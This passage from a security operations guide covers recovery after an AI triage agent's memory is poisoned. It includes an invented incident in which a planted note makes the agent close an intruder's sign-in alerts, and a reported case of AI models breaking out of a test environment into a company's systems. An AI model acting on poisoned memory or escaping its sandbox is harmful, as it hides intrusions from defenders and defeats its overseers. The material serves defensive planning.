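The team also has to find everything the false labels affected. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends undoing a bad state's effects on copies and on other agents, then testing whether the fault can return through any of them. In a SOC, that means looking for copied memory notes, detection rules that engineers loosened because of the closures, and accuracy figures that counted the labels as correct. The dependence map already lists most of these.

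### Why the agent shouldn't check its own closures

An agent with a false note in its memory will probably clear the same alerts again, leaving the team with two matching records. Removing the note isn't enough, because the agent will still make its ordinary mistakes and read the same logs, including any text an attacker planted there.

Another tool built on the same or a related model has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had models grade one another's answers and found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. Panels of models share errors too. In Kohli's tests, cleverer ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when the researcher supplied the correct answers.

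AI can still help if it can move closures up the review queue but never remove them from it. Only an analyst or a fixed rule working from the original logs should clear a closure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share. A team could test the AI on 50 closures that analysts have already re-examined, including known misses. CoSAI warns that attackers can also target AI forensic tools, so the AI should run in isolation.

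### Working through 7,300 closures

If the hypothetical agent was last trustworthy 22.5 days ago, it has since closed about 7,300 alerts, and re-examining them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,200 hours. The table lists the most likely harm first and counts each closed alert once, in the first row it fits.

| Closures to re-examine, in order (invented figures) | Number | Hours | Running total of hours |
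|---|---|---|---|
| Same account, machine, address or memory note as the first sign | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Accounts that can move money or administer systems | 210 | 35 | 50 |
| Sign-ins from a device new to the account | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| Closures after searches that found nothing | 480 | 80 | 150 |
| All other unusual sign-ins | 1,100 | 183 | 333 |
| Everything else, mostly email and malware | 5,315 | 886 | 1,219 |

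The first four rows contain 12% of the closures. The intruder's trail comes first because a compromised agent hides specific activity, and one confirmed alert usually reveals another account or address to search for. Any new lead goes into the first row, even if this delays the other rows.

Before anyone reviews the last two rows, engineers should run fixed searches across all 7,300 closures, which takes minutes and doesn't involve the agent. The searches can list every account that set up outside mail forwarding soon after a closed sign-in alert, and check every link and file against current threat lists, which may now include items that looked clean three weeks ago. Reviewing the last row by hand would cost about $106,000 at $20 a closure, so the team should sample it unless the searches or earlier rows show that the intruder also used email or malware.

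### Running the queue without the agent

New alerts keep arriving while the team works through the old ones. If ten analysts are on duty each day, they have 80 working hours between them. Reading all 333 new alerts takes 56 of those hours, and investigating the suspicious ones takes at least another ten. That leaves 14 hours a day, so the 150 hours of urgent re-examination would take nearly 11 days. The team has to reduce the live queue, and it can choose what to drop by multiplying each alert type's base rate by the harm a miss would cause.

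| Alert type (invented figures) | Alerts a day | Hours a day | Expected loss per unread alert | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cloud settings | 17 | 3 | $1,600 | Analysts |
| Suspicious email | 167 | 28 | $1,120 | Outside provider |
| Unusual sign-in | 67 | 11 | $400 | Analysts |
| Malware on a laptop or server | 83 | 14 | $56 | Left unread for now, with exceptions |

Malware has the lowest expected loss because the team's endpoint program blocks most of it, which lowers the assumed cost of a miss to $10,000. While the provider reads email and most malware alerts wait, analysts have 56 hours a day for the old closures and can finish the first four rows in under three days.

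Fixed rules send alerts that can't wait straight to a person. These include malware on a server, any alert on an administrator's account, and a new outside mail-forwarding address. The rules could also disconnect an infected laptop for 30 minutes. The manager who accepts the gap in malware coverage should record the reason for it, its end date and the number of alerts left unread. Those alerts should stay open so that nobody later assumes they were checked.

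The contract with the provider has to be in place before an incident, and the provider shouldn't use the same agent or model. A fallback AI model also needs advance approval. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). SANS warns in its readiness questions based on the incident that a commercial model's safety controls may refuse to analyse attack evidence. It advises teams to arrange a replacement in advance and check it for hidden behaviour, which Hugging Face admitted it had not done. Alerts also fired during the attack, but at too low a severity and over a weekend, and nobody on call was paged.

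### How often to rehearse

CoSAI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, along with hands-on practice at containment and recovery. OpenAI advises running drills before giving agents broad autonomy. The five-country guidance calls for testing the response to a compromised agent but sets no interval. A reasonable schedule for a SOC is a quarterly discussion and a live shutdown of the agent twice a year, with another shutdown before the agent gains new authority. Nobody appears to have tested which interval works best.

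The closest published drill is Nexus SecOps' *SC-012*, a training scenario in which someone on a late shift adds false articles to a SOC's knowledge base, including one that recommends closing every alert from a certain range of addresses without investigation. CoSAI's more general playbook for poisoned memory has steps for isolating the agent, examining the false entries, deleting or relabelling them and logging the incident. It has none for re-examining what the agent decided while its memory was poisoned, so a SOC that copied it would leave the intruder's alerts closed.

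There is little research on recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, counted 452 proposed safeguards, only two of which concerned recovery. The order of steps here is therefore based mainly on ordinary incident response and on reasoning about how triage agents fail.

A live drill should produce times and counts. The team can time how long it takes to stop the agent from closing alerts and to list every closure since a chosen date, and check whether any old key still works. It can also put test attacks into the manual queue and count how many the analysts catch. SANS suggests practising two serious incidents in the same week, which suits this case because a compromised agent usually means an intruder is already inside.

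### An invented incident, from first sign to recovery

In this invented incident, an intruder who has several employees' passwords signs in to their accounts through one VPN service and does nothing else. Analysts close the alerts as harmless, and the agent proposes a memory note saying that sign-ins through this service belong to travelling staff. An analyst approves the note to cut false alarms. Nine days later, the intruder signs in to a finance clerk's account through the same service and starts reading her mail, and the agent closes the alert.

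The agent now passes on sign-in alerts at a rate of about 25 a month, down from 31, which is well inside the control chart's limits. Three weeks after the analyst approved the note, on a Monday at 9:40 a.m., the agent closes a seeded test in which a test account signs in through that service from a new device. In its report, the agent labels the service "known travel VPN" and cites no log field. The duty manager replays the alert. A clean copy of the agent classifies it as malicious in all ten runs, while a copy with the live memory classifies it as benign in nine of ten.

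At 10:40 the manager stops the agent from closing anything, because every alert type uses the same memory. The team copies the evidence by 11:10 and revokes the agent's keys. One session with the mail-log tool still works, and an engineer ends it at 11:50.

The note is dated three weeks ago, so it could have affected any alert closed since then. The saved records show that the agent used it in closing 90 of them, most of which it would probably have closed anyway. Three analysts start reviewing those 90 at noon. At 3:20 p.m. one opens the finance clerk's sign-in record and finds a sign-in from a device the clerk has never used. The clerk's mailbox contains a draft email, in her name, asking a colleague to change a supplier's bank details before a $180,000 payment on Friday. The analyst phones the clerk, who is at her desk and knows nothing about it, then signs the account out and resets her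 password.

The outside provider takes over email on Tuesday. By Thursday the analysts have finished the first four rows and found one unrelated piece of malware, about as many as they would expect from the agent's normal error rate. They also find a second memory note that repeats the first, and a detection rule that an engineer had loosened for the VPN service because its alerts were always closed as benign. The team deletes both notes and restores the rule.

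| Safeguard (invented incident) | What it achieved | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| A seeded test using an unfamiliar sign-in route | Exposed the fault on Monday | The supplier would have asked about its missing payment |
| A date on every memory note | Fixed the window within minutes | Engineers would have replayed saved versions |
| A record of which notes each closure used | Put 90 closures first | Analysts would have faced about 1,380 sign-in closures, or 230 hours |
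| A provider under contract | Freed 28 hours a day from Tuesday | Re-examination would have run into the following week |

Two safeguards failed. The analyst who approved the note looked only at the sign-ins behind it, which were harmless, and the control chart couldn't detect so small a change. The intruder read the clerk's mail for 12 days, and the company's lawyers have to decide whether it must report the breach.

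The agent returns in stages. For two weeks it labels alerts, but analysts can't see the labels and decide every case themselves. Engineers also test it with 50 seeded attacks, ten of them through VPN services. It catches 49, and the manager lets it close email alerts again. Analysts still handle the sign-in alerts themselves. The failed test goes into the fixed test set, and memory notes now expire after 30 days.
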